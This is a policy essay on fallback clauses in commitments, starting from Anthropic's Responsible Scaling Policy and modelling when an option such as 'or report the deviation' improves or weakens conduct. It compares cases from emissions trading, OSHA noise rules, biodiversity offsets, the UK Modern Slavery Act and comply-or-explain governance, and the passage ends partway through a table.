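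Suppose a Risk Report in March describes a filter that screens every conversation for help with biological weapons. In May, Anthropic turns the filter off for one product for three weeks while engineers fix a fault, and it discloses this in its August report. Anthropic has complied on the choice reading, but on the repair reading it broke its promise in May and then made the disclosure that the breach required.

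The wording favors the choice reading, in which using the fallback keeps the promise. No phrase like "failing that" ranks one option below the other. Anthropic also mentions "changes" alongside "deviations", and a change to a safeguard may well be an improvement. The repair reading would also make every trivial departure from a long technical description a breach.

The clause most resembles an optional obligation in French law, where one performance is principally due but the debtor, here the company, may substitute another. The word "deviation" does imply a standard to deviate from, and the requirement that the next Risk Report discuss what noteworthy deviations meant for the overall level of risk is rather like accounting for a failure. But these terms show only that Anthropic treats its descriptions as the normal course, not that it promised to follow them without exception.

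The sentence about ongoing changes has no "or", so a report cannot satisfy it. If Anthropic permanently replaced the filter with a much weaker one and made no serious attempt to limit the added risk, it would fall short even after full disclosure. However, the sentence says "should" where the previous one says "will", and it requires only effort. The readings give these results:

| What happens | Choice reading | Repair reading |
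|---|---|---|
| Anthropic reports a temporary deviation | Promise kept | Promise broken, then repaired |
| Anthropic does not report a noteworthy deviation | Open breach | Open breach |
| Anthropic reports a lasting change that significantly raises risk, after a strong attempt to avoid this | Promise kept | Promise broken, then repaired |
| Anthropic reports such a change but made no strong attempt | "Or" clause kept, duty of effort broken | Both broken; the report repairs only the first |

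Anthropic's promise to maintain its ASL-3 protections looks stricter than section 3.2 because it has no "or report" alternative. Three weeks without the filter would seem to break that promise, whatever the August report disclosed. But the promise appears in a summary of Anthropic's plans, and according to a footnote, the summary adds nothing to the commitments it draws on. The promise may therefore require no more than section 3.2, which allows reporting as an alternative, though the policy does not make clear which reading is correct.

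### What depends on the reading

On the choice reading, critics can say that turning off the filter was unwise or that Anthropic gave itself too easy an alternative, but not that it broke its word. On the repair reading, they can say that it broke its word, though a good excuse and a prompt report would reduce the blame.

Which reading applies also affects Anthropic's internal procedures. The company promises to investigate staff reports of possible noncompliance and to take corrective action if they prove correct. It updates the Board on these reports every quarter, and promptly notifies the Board if a substantiated report involves a material safety risk. An employee who complained about the filter in May would be right on the repair reading, but on the choice reading it would be too early to tell, because Anthropic could still comply by reporting the deviation in August.

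Under French law, if a debtor puts off choosing, the other party can give notice after a reasonable period and then make the choice or end the contract. The RSP gives the public no comparable right. The Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy, and an outside reviewer checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its main procedural commitments. Because that review covers procedure and not outcomes, the reviewer would probably check whether Anthropic reported the deviation, not whether the deviation was acceptable.

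The readings also differ on whether Anthropic must turn the filter back on. If reporting is an alternative, Anthropic can leave the filter off and report that, subject to its duty of effort on lasting changes. If reporting is a repair, Anthropic must still run the filter after it reports, much as some fines leave the original duty in place. Anthropic can restore the filter, although it cannot take back any dangerous answers the model gave in May.

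Even the repair reading has a limited effect, because each Risk Report contains a new description. If the August report describes a weaker filter than the March one, Anthropic's practices only have to match the weaker filter from then on. The main protection against a gradual decline is then the duty to make a strong attempt.

Repeated use of the fallback raises a similar problem. If the promise lets the company choose between complying and reporting a deviation, it can report ten deviations without breaking the promise. Otherwise, each deviation is a breach, and ten of them suggest that the company may not intend to do what it described. Governatori and Rotolo's logic is little help here because it classifies a situation as sub-ideal without measuring how bad it is, which they left for future work.

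Anthropic's distinction between ongoing and temporary changes could help. A filter that is off for one week in every month is arguably an ongoing change, even if each interruption is temporary. But the policy defines neither word, and each change in a series might be too small to raise risk significantly. Outsiders can at least count the noteworthy deviations, including temporary ones, because each Risk Report must address them. On the choice reading, this count would show how often Anthropic had used the alternative, not how often it had broken a promise.

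## When does adding a fallback improve conduct, and when does it worsen it?

A fallback improves a firm's conduct when the firm would otherwise have broken its promise outright, and worsens it when the firm would otherwise have kept its original promise. The same clause can do both, so its overall effect depends on how often each case occurs and how much protection the fallback gives. A small model illustrates how these factors combine, but its numbers are not estimates for any real company.

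### A firm with three options

Suppose a firm has promised to do X, such as having a safeguard ready before it releases a product. Three costs matter to it:

- c, the cost of doing X, the primary duty
- y, the cost of doing Y, the fallback
- L, the expected cost of open breach, where the firm does neither. This includes fines, lost customers and embarrassment, weighted by how likely they are.

Without a fallback, the firm does X if c is at most L, and otherwise breaks its promise. With a fallback, it does X, carries out the fallback, or breaks its promise, whichever costs it least.

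Suppose there are 100 cases in which c ranges evenly from 0 to 100, and L is 40. Without a fallback, the firm does X in the 40 cases where c is lowest and breaks its promise in the other 60. If each X counts as one unit of protection and each breach as zero, the total is 40.

If the promise includes a fallback, Y, that costs 30, the firm no longer has any reason to break the promise, because Y is cheaper than breaking it. The firm does X in 30 cases and Y in 70. If Y protects people half as well as X, total protection rises from 40 to 65. If Y protects them only a tenth as well, total protection falls from 40 to 37.

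The fallback changes what the firm does in 70 cases. In 60 of them, the firm would have done nothing and now does Y. In the other 10, where X costs between 30 and 40, the firm would have done X and now does Y because Y is cheaper. If v is the value of Y as a fraction of the value of X, the gain is 60v and the loss is 10(1 − v). The gain exceeds the loss when v is greater than one seventh.

For any fallback that burdens the developer less than a breach would, the break-even value is (L − y)/(100 − y), so a less burdensome fallback must give more protection to be worthwhile. If y is 10 instead of 30, Y must be worth at least a third of X.

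Better enforcement also raises the break-even value. If L is 80 and the fallback still costs 30, Y must be worth five sevenths of X, because the firm would have done X in 80 cases without the fallback. A low-cost fallback can therefore improve conduct when firms mostly break the original promise, but make it much worse when they mostly keep it. Such a clause can do less harm in a weakly enforced voluntary policy than in a well-enforced law.

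One way to avoid the loss is to restrict when the firm may use the fallback. If it may do Y only when X would cost more than 40, it does X in 40 cases and Y in 60. Total protection is then at least 40, even if Y provides none, and 46 if Y protects a tenth as much as X. But someone has to check what X would cost, and the firm knows this better than anyone else.

Any condition on using a fallback also gives the firm something to misreport. Williams and Freund (2026) argued in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that if Anthropic had kept its pause commitment but proceeded under an escape clause that depended on competitors, it would have had an incentive to argue that its models added little risk, even when that was untrue.

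### Capping the cost of compliance

Economists have studied a similar problem in pollution control. Under cap-and-trade, a regulator issues a fixed number of permits to pollute, which firms can buy and sell. This fixes total emissions, but nobody knows beforehand how much it will cost to stay within the cap. A tax on emissions fixes the price of each ton but not the total emitted.

Roberts and Spence (1976), in *Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty*, proposed combining the two. A firm needs permits, but it can also pay a set charge for each ton it emits beyond them. This charge, now usually called a safety valve, is a fallback. Firms stay within the cap if cutting emissions turns out to be cheap and pay the charge if it is expensive, so no firm has to spend more than the charge to avoid a ton of pollution. In the model above, y has the same role.

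The best combination of permits and a charge is at least as efficient as the best tax or the best permit scheme alone because, as Stranlund (2009) explains in *A Safety Valve for Emissions Trading*, both are special cases of the combination. If the charge is so high that no firm ever pays it, only the permits matter, and if there are so few permits that every firm pays the charge, the scheme works like a tax.

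This result applies to well-chosen fallbacks, and a charge set too low can still do harm. Efficiency also takes into account the firms' costs, whereas the protection totals above include only the harm to everyone else. If X costs a firm 95 and prevents harm worth 50, it is efficient to let the firm avoid X.

Stranlund worked out the best way to combine permits with a safety valve. The regulator should issue fewer permits than it would without the safety valve, so firms face a stricter primary duty but can pay a charge instead of meeting it. If every additional ton does the same damage, the charge should equal the best pure tax. If each ton does more damage than the one before, the charge should be higher. The more steeply damage rises, the higher the charge should be and the less often firms should end up paying it. Steeper damage also calls for somewhat more permits, which makes the primary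 duty easier while the fallback becomes more expensive.

Some climate proposals set the charge at $7 or $10 a ton, low enough that firms would probably have paid it often, while another set it so high that firms would hardly ever pay. A low charge is easier to defend for greenhouse gases than for many other pollutants. One year's emissions add little to the stock already in the air, so each additional ton in a given year does almost the same damage.

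With severe AI risks, by contrast, weakening a safeguard might do little harm up to a point and enormous harm beyond it. In that case, Stranlund's result supports a burdensome fallback that developers rarely use. But the comparison assumes that a regulator can measure emissions and collect the charge, whereas a developer's fallback may be hard to check and may place very little burden on the developer.

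A safety valve also lets firms exceed the cap by any amount at the same price. In *Quantities with Prices*, Burtraw, Holt and colleagues (2022) build on Roberts and Spence by having the supply of permits rise gradually with their price, so that additional pollution becomes increasingly expensive. A safety policy could similarly impose stricter requirements for each repeated deviation. The first might require only a published explanation, the second the board's approval, and the third a delay to the next release.

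### A severe fallback needs a credible threat

Suppose instead that the fallback is burdensome, such as a long pause in releases, with y at 60. If L is still 40, the firm never uses the fallback, because it loses less by breaking its promise. It does X in 40 cases and breaks its promise in 60, exactly as it did without a fallback, so a promise to pause may sound strict without changing what the firm does.

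A severe fallback can help if it makes a breach more damaging to the firm. A firm that promises only to "manage risks responsibly" can dispute almost any accusation that it broke its word. But if it promises to withhold a product until a named safeguard is ready, anyone can see when it releases the product without the safeguard. Suppose this clarity raises L from 40 to 70. The firm then does X in 60 cases and Y in 40, and never openly breaks its promise.

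| Promise | Firm does X | Firm does Y | Open breach | Protection if Y is worth half of X | Protection if Y is worth a tenth of X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fallback, L = 40 | 40 | 0 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| Mild fallback (y = 30), L = 40 | 30 | 70 | 0 | 65 | 37 |
| Severe fallback (y = 60), L = 40 | 40 | 0 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| Severe fallback (y = 60), L = 70 | 60 | 40 | 0 | 80 | 64 |
| No fallback, L = 70 | 70 | 0 | 30 | 70 | 70 |

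As the last row shows, much of the improvement would come from the higher L even without a fallback. When L is 70, the severe fallback adds protection only if Y is worth more than a quarter of X. Withholding a dangerous model easily meets that condition. The argument's weak point is the assumption that a clearer promise raises L so much.

Whether a fallback improves conduct depends on whether anyone believes the firm will carry out its threat. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) analyzed threats that the person making them would rather not carry out. If such a threat works, nobody has to carry it out, so a larger threat is no worse for the person making it. Schelling considered a threat too large only if its size made people stop believing it, as might happen if a city threatened to imprison people for overtime parking. A developer's promise to stop all development indefinitely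 invites similar doubts.

Schelling also pointed out that when a threat fails to deter someone, both sides have an interest in dropping it. The punishment can no longer prevent the act and would only hurt them both. This problem is worse for a pause commitment because the developer is threatening itself. When its safeguards are late, its managers want to release the model and its customers want to use it. The people the pause would protect usually have no say in the decision.

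Schelling therefore advised leaving as little room as possible for judgment in carrying out a threat. If the limits are vague, everyone can conveniently agree that nobody has crossed them. His example was the Economic Cooperation Administration, the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan. In 1950 it announced that it would give more aid to countries with especially sound policies and less to countries without them. But it hadn't yet set the base amounts, so nobody could later tell whether it had added or subtracted anything. A developer that promises "additional precautions" without describing its normal ones creates the same problem.

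Some of Schelling's other examples suggest ways to make a severe fallback more believable:

- Give up control over it. A bank puts a time lock on its vault so that a robber gains nothing by threatening the staff. A developer whose own leaders can waive or amend a pause has kept the key.
- Give someone else the power to enforce it. Schelling observed that the "right" to be sued is useful to a company, because it lets other people rely on the company's promises.
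- Attach it to something visible. A law can punish people for carrying weapons instead of waiting for them to use them. Outsiders can see more easily whether a developer has missed the date for a security audit than whether its model has reached a capability threshold.
- Divide it into smaller steps. A donor that threatens to end all foreign aid may not be believed, because ending it would hurt both sides. A small cut for each misuse of funds is more credible, and the donor has a reason to make the first few cuts to show that it is serious.

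A developer could apply the last idea by refusing new customers after missing one security deadline and holding back its next model after missing a second. Each step would cost the company less than a general pause, and the company would show early whether it meant to keep its word.

### Denying the trigger

So far, we have assumed that the firm accepts that its duty applies. But a firm that decides for itself whether the trigger has occurred can avoid both X and Y by denying that it has.

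Let q be the chance that someone exposes a false denial, and M the firm's loss if that happens. The expected cost of denial is then q × M. If open breach costs more than the fallback, the firm denies that the trigger occurred whenever c and y are both greater than q × M.

Suppose X costs 80, the fallback costs 60, and exposure would cost 100. A firm that admits its duty applies will choose the fallback and pay 60. If it denies that the duty applies, its expected cost is 100 times q, the chance of exposure. When q is 0.25, denial has an expected cost of 25, so the firm denies the duty. When q is 0.7, the expected cost is 70, so the firm admits it. The firm switches from denial to admission at a q of 0.6, where both cost 60.

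*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) derives the same condition for people who can report their own offenses. A person will confess only if the penalty for confessing is no more than the chance of an investigation multiplied by the penalty for staying silent. If an authority sets the penalty for confessing equal to that product, people have the same reason as before to avoid the offense, and the authority saves the cost of investigating those who confess. But it must keep investigating some of those who don't, or nobody will have a reason to confess.

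For safety policies, this limits how severe a fallback can be. If q is 0.25 and M is 100, the firm won't admit that it owes a fallback costing more than 25. For it to admit to one costing 60, outsiders would have to raise q to 0.6 or M to 240. M has limits too. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, the penalty can't exceed a maximum that might represent everything the offender owns. For a voluntary policy, M may consist mostly of damage to the developer's reputation.

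The next table applies the severe fallback to all 100 cases, with y at 60, L at 70 and M at 100.

| Chance of exposing a denial | Firm does X | Firm does Y | Firm denies the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 25 | 0 | 75 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 0.7 | 60 | 40 | 0 |

The middle row shows that a severe fallback can improve a firm's conduct somewhat while leading it to conceal its failures. Before the firm adopted the fallback, when L was 40, it would have admitted the trigger in every case and openly broken its promise in 60 of them, because the penalty for an open breach was lower than the expected 50 for a denial. Now it does X in 50 cases, up from 40, and conceals the other 50, so the public no longer learns when it falls short. Holden Karnofsky, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), reported feeling "enormous" pressure of this kind inside Anthropic, though he did not think the company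 had made unreasonable calls.

When test results are ambiguous, a company can issue a denial without lying, because it can sincerely prefer the less burdensome interpretation. Ambiguity also reduces M, because a company that turns out to be wrong can say that it made a reasonable judgment.

A firm can also avoid looking for problems. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, examined the concern that firms check their own environmental compliance too rarely because they fear that others will use the results against them. A regulator has to give firms reasons both to look for problems and to fix them. Pfaff and Sanchirico showed that the usual remedies were inadequate and proposed making fines depend on how much effort a firm had put into investigating. A safety policy could similarly treat a model as past the threshold unless the developer had tested it thoroughly, so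 that the developer would gain nothing by not testing.

American environmental policy offers some evidence about what firms choose to report. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) recounts that regulators imposed significant fines on some firms for violations the firms had uncovered in their own audits. Several states responded by keeping audit documents out of court. In 1995 the Environmental Protection Agency adopted a policy to encourage firms to find, disclose and correct their own violations. The paper found that firms disclosed more, but that the violations they disclosed were minor compared with those the agency's audits uncovered.

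The model would predict this if minor violations are cheap to admit and fix. It doesn't prove that firms were hiding serious ones, since the agency may have chosen to audit places where it expected serious problems. Still, more reports don't necessarily mean that firms are reporting the violations that matter most.

A severe fallback therefore needs a trigger that others can check. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for rigorous outside assessment of leading AI companies' safety and security practices, partly to give assurance to the people who bear the risks. In the model, such audits help by raising q, but they would have to cover the evidence for the trigger, including how hard the developer tried to draw out the AI system's abilities. An audit that only confirmed that the developer had followed its own procedures might leave q almost unchanged.

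A mild fallback may work better than a demanding one when outsiders can't check much. If the expected cost of denial is 25, the firm does X in 25 of 100 cases and denies that the trigger occurred in the other 75, whether the fallback costs 30 or 60. If the fallback costs only 20, the firm does X in 20 cases and admits to owing Y in the other 80. The milder fallback gives more protection if Y provides more than one sixteenth as much protection as X. A duty to explain could meet that standard if the explanation led to modest precautions, and the public would also learn that the trigger had occurred.

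### What the model leaves out

The model assumes the firm has already made its promise, but under a voluntary policy the firm must first decide whether to make one. In the examples where the firm can't deny the trigger, the promise costs it an average of 32 per case without a fallback, 25.5 with the mild fallback, and 42 with the severe one when L is 70. If making the promise is worth 30 per case to the firm, perhaps because customers and employees trust it more, it will agree only to the version with the mild fallback. If Y is worth a tenth of X, that version provides 37 units of protection, which may still be more than the firm would provide without a promise.

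Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, found a similar advantage in trade agreements. In their model, governments face unpredictable political pressure to protect domestic industries. An escape clause lets them depart from the agreement temporarily at a cost set in advance, which makes agreements easier to reach and more durable. If the cost is too low, governments will use the clause routinely, and if it is too high, the clause gives them little relief.

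The analysis so far also omits preparation over time, which strengthens the case for severe fallbacks. Suppose X will cost the firm 80 if it waits, but spending 25 now would reduce that to 30, for a total of 55. A firm with a fallback costing 30 has no reason to prepare, because it can wait and use the fallback. A firm facing a credible fallback of 60 will prepare and then do X, as supporters of pause commitments hope. But it won't prepare if it can deny that the trigger has been met at an expected cost of 25.

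The firm in the model also knows exactly what X costs. Suppose instead that the cost is equally likely to be 20 or 80. The average is 50, so a firm with a fallback costing 30 would use the fallback without attempting X, even though X would be cheaper half the time. A fallback that first required the firm to spend a short period attempting X could avoid some of these mistakes.

The model also weights every case equally, although the most dangerous AI models may need the most expensive safeguards. If the harm rises in proportion to c, the mild fallback becomes worthwhile once Y is worth one thirteenth of X, instead of one seventh, because it adds some protection in the most dangerous cases, where the firm would otherwise have done nothing. But a weak fallback may also be least effective in those cases. An explanation might give users of a slightly risky product enough warning but do almost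 nothing to reduce the danger from a model that can help someone build a weapon.

Rivals can change the costs after the firm has made its promise. A pause costs more when a competitor is about to release a similar model. If this raises y from 60 to 90 while L stays at 70, the firm no longer pauses. It does X in 70 cases and openly breaks its promise in 30. L may also fall if competitors have already broken similar promises, since another breach attracts less attention.

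Finally, the firm in the model cares only about cost, whereas people often keep promises because they think they should. Giving them an approved alternative can weaken that motive. For example, when Israeli day-care centers began fining parents for arriving late, more parents came late. In the model, a fallback that costs more than a breach changes nothing, and a cheaper one stops the firm from doing X only when X costs more than the fallback. If a fallback also makes people feel free not to do X, it could reduce protection more than it does in the model.

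## What happens when the fallback is easier than the primary duty?

When the fallback is easier, firms often go straight to it, even if the rule tells them to attempt the primary duty first. American employers have relied on earplugs where they could have quieted the machines, and land developers have destroyed wetlands they could have built around, promising to replace them. British law lets a large company meet its duty to report on forced labor by stating that it has taken no action against it. British rules on company boards let a company explain why it hasn't complied instead of complying, but that fallback has a better record, partly because shareholders who dislike an explanation can vote against the directors.

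### Noise at work: earplugs before quieter machines

Safety specialists rank protections in a "hierarchy of controls". Removing or isolating the hazard comes first, and protective equipment comes last because it works only if workers wear it properly and all the time.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, has used this order in its noise rule since 1971. The rule, 29 CFR 1910.95(b)(1), applies when noise exceeds a limit equivalent to an average of 90 decibels over an eight-hour day. The current text still requires employers to use "feasible administrative or engineering controls". Engineering controls include quieter machines and enclosures around noisy ones, while administrative controls include rotating workers to reduce each person's time in the noise. If these don't bring the noise within the limit, the employer must also provide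 earplugs or earmuffs.

Whether an employer may use the fallback therefore depends on what "feasible" means. According to OSHA (2010), the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, a separate body that hears employers' challenges to OSHA's citations, repeatedly changed its interpretation of the word. In 1976 the Commission decided it had to weigh the costs of controls against their benefits. The next year it considered the case of Castle & Cooke, a food company whose plants could have met the limit with engineering controls. It ruled that the benefits didn't justify the cost, because the hearing loss avoided would not be life-threatening or, in most cases, seriously debilitating.

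A federal appeals court upheld that decision in 1982. A month later, the Commission switched to a stricter reading, based on a Supreme Court ruling that "feasible" in another part of the safety law meant "capable of being done". In 1984 it switched back by two votes to one, and the two members in the majority gave different reasons. One thought the rule was unenforceable because it contained no criteria for feasibility, but he preferred a cost-benefit test to leaving judges without guidance.

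OSHA had meanwhile changed its enforcement policy. From December 1983, it cited employers for failing to use engineering or administrative controls only in two situations:

- The noise was so loud, at around 100 decibels, that protectors alone could not reliably reduce it to the limit.
- The controls would cost less than an effective hearing conservation program, which includes noise monitoring, hearing tests, training and protectors.

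The rule still required employers to quiet the machine if they could, but inspectors now asked whether earplugs were cheaper. The dissenting member of the Commission pointed out in 1984 that earplugs would almost always be cheaper. OSHA later agreed, and acknowledged that it rarely issued citations for missing noise controls. The comparison is also odd because employers must run a hearing conservation program for workers exposed to an average of 85 decibels or more, so a control that reduces noise from 95 decibels to 88 doesn't save them the cost of the program.

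An example in OSHA's technical manual for inspectors shows how this changes the meaning of "feasible". A furniture factory has a wood planer that exposes all 100 of its workers to noise. Enclosing the planer would cost about $681 a year over ten years, and rebuilding it with quieter cutters would cost $1,000 a year. Under one of the manual's methods, both are feasible because each costs less than a hearing conservation program for the 100 workers, which costs $39,400 a year. If the planer were in a separate room with only two operators, their program would cost $838 a year. The enclosure would still be feasible but the rebuild would not, even though the factory could afford it just as easily.

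### The attempt to restore the order

In October 2010, OSHA proposed to return to the ordinary meaning of "feasible". An employer would have to use engineering or administrative controls unless the cost threatened its ability to stay in business. Even then, it would not be exempt if it was struggling because it had fallen behind its industry's safety standards. OSHA argued that the existing policy had reversed the rule's priorities and virtually eliminated the requirement to use controls.

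Employers objected to the cost. The law firm Crowell & Moring told clients in *Proposed OSHA Noise Regulations Reverse Long-Standing Interpretations* (2010) that the change would shift the focus from "cost-effective and well-established" protectors to substantially more expensive measures. The trade magazine ISHN reported in *OSHA official explains recent noise policy politics* (2011) that more than 30 industry groups protested. The National Hearing Conservation Association disagreed with them. Its past president, Rick Neitzel, told ISHN that the real outcry should have come when OSHA adopted its enforcement policy, which had "effectively gutted" an important protection.

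OSHA (2010) had extended the comment period to March 21, 2011, but it withdrew the proposal on January 19, 2011. The US Department of Labor announced that the problem needed more public outreach and "many more resources than we had originally anticipated", and that OSHA was sensitive to the possible costs. Earlier that month, the head of OSHA had met with the offices of two senators after receiving a letter from them. OSHA promised to study other approaches, and its *Stakeholder Meeting on Preventing Occupational Hearing Loss* (2011) summarizes a four-hour discussion held that November. OSHA's technical manual, updated in 2022, still explains how to compare the cost of controls with the cost of a hearing program.

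The dispute shows how hard it can be to remove an easy fallback. By 2010, employers had relied on the 1983 policy for 27 years, and they saw a return to the rule's original order of priority as a new burden.

### How well the earplugs work

Hearing protectors can work well. *Interventions to prevent occupational noise-induced hearing loss* (Tikka, Verbeek and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 29 studies and found that protectors reduced noise by about 20 decibels on average. But in two randomized trials, earplugs gave about 9 decibels less protection to people who had not been taught how to insert them.

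Many workers also don't wear their hearing protectors. *Prevalence of hearing protection device non-use among noise-exposed US workers* (Green, Masterson and Themann, 2021) reports that 53 percent of noise-exposed workers in a 2014 national survey wore protectors half the time or less, not significantly different from 56 percent in 2007. The figure for manufacturing was much lower, at 28 percent. In *Hearing Protection Among Workers Exposed to Occupational Noise*, a study of the South African aluminum industry, only 51 percent of workers reported always wearing protectors.

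Short gaps in protection matter more than one might expect. Green and colleagues explain that a hearing protector that reduces noise by 30 decibels gives an effective reduction of only 10 if the worker removes it for a tenth of the day. Every 10 decibels is a tenfold difference in sound energy, and a worker who is unprotected for a tenth of the day receives at least a tenth of the full energy, however good the protector is.

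OSHA allows for some of this. Under its *29 CFR 1910.95(b)(1), Guidelines for Noise Enforcement; Appendix A*, inspectors considering whether to require engineering controls assume that a hearing protector gives half its laboratory protection. For a worker exposed to 98 decibels who wears a protector rated at 25, they subtract 7 from the rating as a measurement correction and halve the remaining 18, which gives an estimated exposure of 89 decibels, just within the limit. But they don't halve the rating when checking whether the protector is adequate for the hearing conservation program, so their estimate for the same worker is then 80 decibels.

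A Chinese auto parts factory required its workers to wear earplugs but didn't train them individually. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Earplugs in Preventing Noise-Induced Hearing Loss* found that the earplugs reduced noise by only 7 decibels on average and had no detectable effect on hearing loss. High-frequency hearing loss affected 65 percent of these workers, compared with 33 percent of a group of health department employees, though the two groups may have differed in other ways.

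It is less clear how much hearing loss the 1983 policy has caused. The Department of Labor counted nearly 125,000 American workers with significant, permanent hearing loss between 2004 and the withdrawal of the proposal. But *CDC Grand Rounds* reports that the risk of new hearing loss among workers fell by 46 percent between 1986–1990 and 2006–2010, while the policy was in force. Less noise and greater use of protectors may both have contributed. In Occupational Health & Safety's *Noise News* (2016), Neitzel described data in which average exposures above OSHA's limit dropped sharply after 1979 but had not fallen since about 2000. None of these figures shows what would have happened if OSHA had enforced the original order.

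The evidence for engineering controls also has gaps. Tikka and colleagues found no controlled field studies of them. They found 107 case studies in which quieter equipment, enclosures and similar changes reduced machine noise by roughly 11 to 20 decibels, but these lacked long-term follow-up. They also found that noise exposure in underground coal mines fell by the equivalent of about 4.5 decibels after stricter legislation, but they considered this evidence very weak. *Classification of audiograms in the prevention of noise-induced hearing loss* describes a "hierarchy reversal", in which researchers have studied protectors and hearing tests extensively but have hardly studied engineering controls. When most employers use the fallback, researchers have fewer chances to learn how well the primary duty works.

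Noise controls are sometimes inexpensive. OSHA's manual describes how Colgate-Palmolive spent $2 million on 250 noise-reduction projects, which lowered noise by about 6 decibels on average for more than 5,000 workers. That is about $400 per worker, roughly what many companies spend per worker on a hearing conservation program in a year. The company chose the projects itself and won an award for them, so other firms might not do as well. But a firm that can always fall back on earplugs has little reason to find out whether controls would work at a similar cost.

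### Biodiversity: offsets before avoidance

Many countries apply a similar order to construction that damages nature. A developer must first avoid harm, then minimize what it can't avoid and restore what it can. It may offset only the damage that remains after these steps, by creating, restoring or protecting habitat elsewhere. The usual aim is "no net loss", meaning the gains at least equal the losses.

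In *The ecological outcomes of biodiversity offsets under "no net loss" policies* (2019), zu Ermgassen and colleagues searched more than 15,000 articles and found only 32 reports of offsets' actual outcomes. About a third of the policies and individual offsets in these reports achieved no net loss, mostly in wetlands. That figure may be too high, because most of the studies measured the area of habitat and not its quality. The policies and offsets that succeeded usually did so because a large multiplier required the developer to provide much more habitat than it destroyed. Two thirds of the world's offsets are in forests, but none of the four forest studies found that offsets had achieved no net loss.

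The review also found no evidence of success for "avoided loss" offsets, in which a developer protects existing habitat instead of creating more. Such an offset compensates for the developer's damage only if someone would otherwise have destroyed the protected habitat.

Two later evaluations tested this directly. In *Evaluating the impact of biodiversity offsetting on native vegetation* (2023), zu Ermgassen and colleagues compared offset sites in Victoria, Australia, with similar land outside the program and detected no effect from about 2,700 hectares of avoided-loss offsets. Woody vegetation increased on a smaller group of sites meant for regrowth, but most of the increase would probably have happened anyway. In *On track to achieve no net loss of forest at Madagascar's biggest mine* (2022), Devenish and colleagues found that by early 2020 the mine's offsets had prevented about four fifths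 as much deforestation as the mine had caused, and were likely to make up the rest soon afterward. The estimate was uncertain, but it suggests that protecting a forest can work where people are rapidly clearing the land around it.

It is harder to measure whether developers skip avoidance, because a planner who moves a road early on may leave no record of it. Clare and colleagues (2011) examined the question in *Where is the avoidance in the implementation of wetland law and policy?*, using two decades of literature and 33 interviews in Alberta, Canada. They reported broad agreement that decision-makers ignored avoidance more often than they applied it. The reasons included a lack of agreement on what counted as avoidance and too much confidence in people's ability to build new wetlands. Officials also enforced the compensation requirements poorly, which made the fallback even easier.

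A developer may fail to deliver even the easier option. For *Lost Nature* (2024), University of Sheffield researchers visited 42 new housing developments in England and found only about half of the ecological features, such as hedges and nest boxes, that the housing developers had promised. Regulators had accepted these promises as conditions of planning permission.

### Forced labor: a statement that the company did nothing

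Section 54 of the UK's Modern Slavery Act 2015 applies to companies that do business in the UK and have an annual turnover of at least £36 million. Each year, such a company must publish a statement of the steps it has taken to ensure there is no slavery or human trafficking in its business or supply chains. Under section 54(4)(b), it may instead publish "a statement that the organisation has taken no such steps".

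This is a choice rather than a repair, in the terms used for Anthropic's "or". The Act requires disclosure, not action, so a company that admits it has done nothing has fully complied. Lawmakers hoped that customers, investors and campaigners would read the statements and put pressure on companies with poor ones, so that companies would be too embarrassed to use the second option.

That required companies to publish statements and people to read them. The government's *Independent Review of the Modern Slavery Act 2015* (2019) cited an estimate that about 40 percent of the companies covered were not complying at all. The government can ask a court to order a company to comply, but the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Modern Slavery Act: Five years of reporting* (2021) found that the government had never done so.

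The statements were often weak. In 2022, the Financial Reporting Council, which oversees UK corporate reporting, and the Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner published a study of 100 large listed companies. About one in ten had no statement, and only a third of the statements were clear and easy to read. Few companies need to admit that they have taken no steps, because they can describe a policy and a training course without showing that either made any difference.

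The 2019 review recommended abolishing the "no steps" option, making the main topics of the statement compulsory and introducing penalties. In 2020 the government agreed to make the topics compulsory, but Parliament still hadn't passed the change when a House of Lords committee reviewed the Act in October 2024. The committee recommended requiring companies to investigate and address the risks in their supply chains. In July 2025, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights also called for such a duty, along with a ban on imports made with forced labor. Both proposals would create the primary duty that section 54 lacks, rather than only improve the explanation.

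### Corporate governance: when an explanation can be enough

The UK has used "comply or explain" for company boards since the Cadbury Report of 1992. The UK Corporate Governance Code has provisions on, for example, directors' independence and how long a chair should serve. Under the stock exchange listing rules, a company that departs from a provision must identify it and give its reasons.

The case for this fallback is that no single board structure suits every company. For instance, a founder might need to stay on as chair during a difficult transition, and the company's investors may be better judges of that than a regulator. When carrying out the primary duty would have been a mistake, an easy fallback does no harm.

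In *Corporate governance in the UK: Is the comply or explain approach working?*, Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2010) followed 245 non-financial companies from 1998 to 2004. Compliance rose over the period, but companies gave no reason for almost a fifth of their departures, and many of the reasons they did give were standard phrases. In a 2009 study for the European Commission, which covered companies across the European Union, more than 60 percent of departures lacked a sufficient explanation.

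MacNeil and Li (2006) studied large British companies that repeatedly departed from the Code and found signs that shareholders tolerated this as long as the shares performed well. If so, shareholders were judging each company by its results instead of its reasons for departing from the Code. That may be sensible for investors who care mainly about returns, but it gives the company little warning before something goes wrong.

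There is also evidence that good explanations are informative. In *One Size Does Not Fit All, After All* (2007), Arcot and Bruno distinguished companies that gave specific, genuine reasons when they departed from the Code from those that gave poor reasons or none. The companies with good reasons outperformed all the others, including those that complied fully. Well-run companies may simply write better explanations, so this doesn't show that departing from the Code made them successful. But a regulator who counted only compliance would have marked down some of the best performers.

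In 2021 the Financial Reporting Council published guidance on what an explanation should contain. A company should describe its circumstances, give a convincing reason, discuss any risks and how it is reducing them, and state when it expects to comply. Giving a date makes an explanation much harder to reuse, because readers can check the next year whether the company kept to it.

### Who decides, on what proof, and who reads it

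The four rules give different people the power to decide that the fallback is good enough.

| Rule | Who decides that the fallback will do | What they must show | Who can object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace noise | The employer, subject to inspection | Protectors are cheaper and bring the noise within the limit | OSHA |
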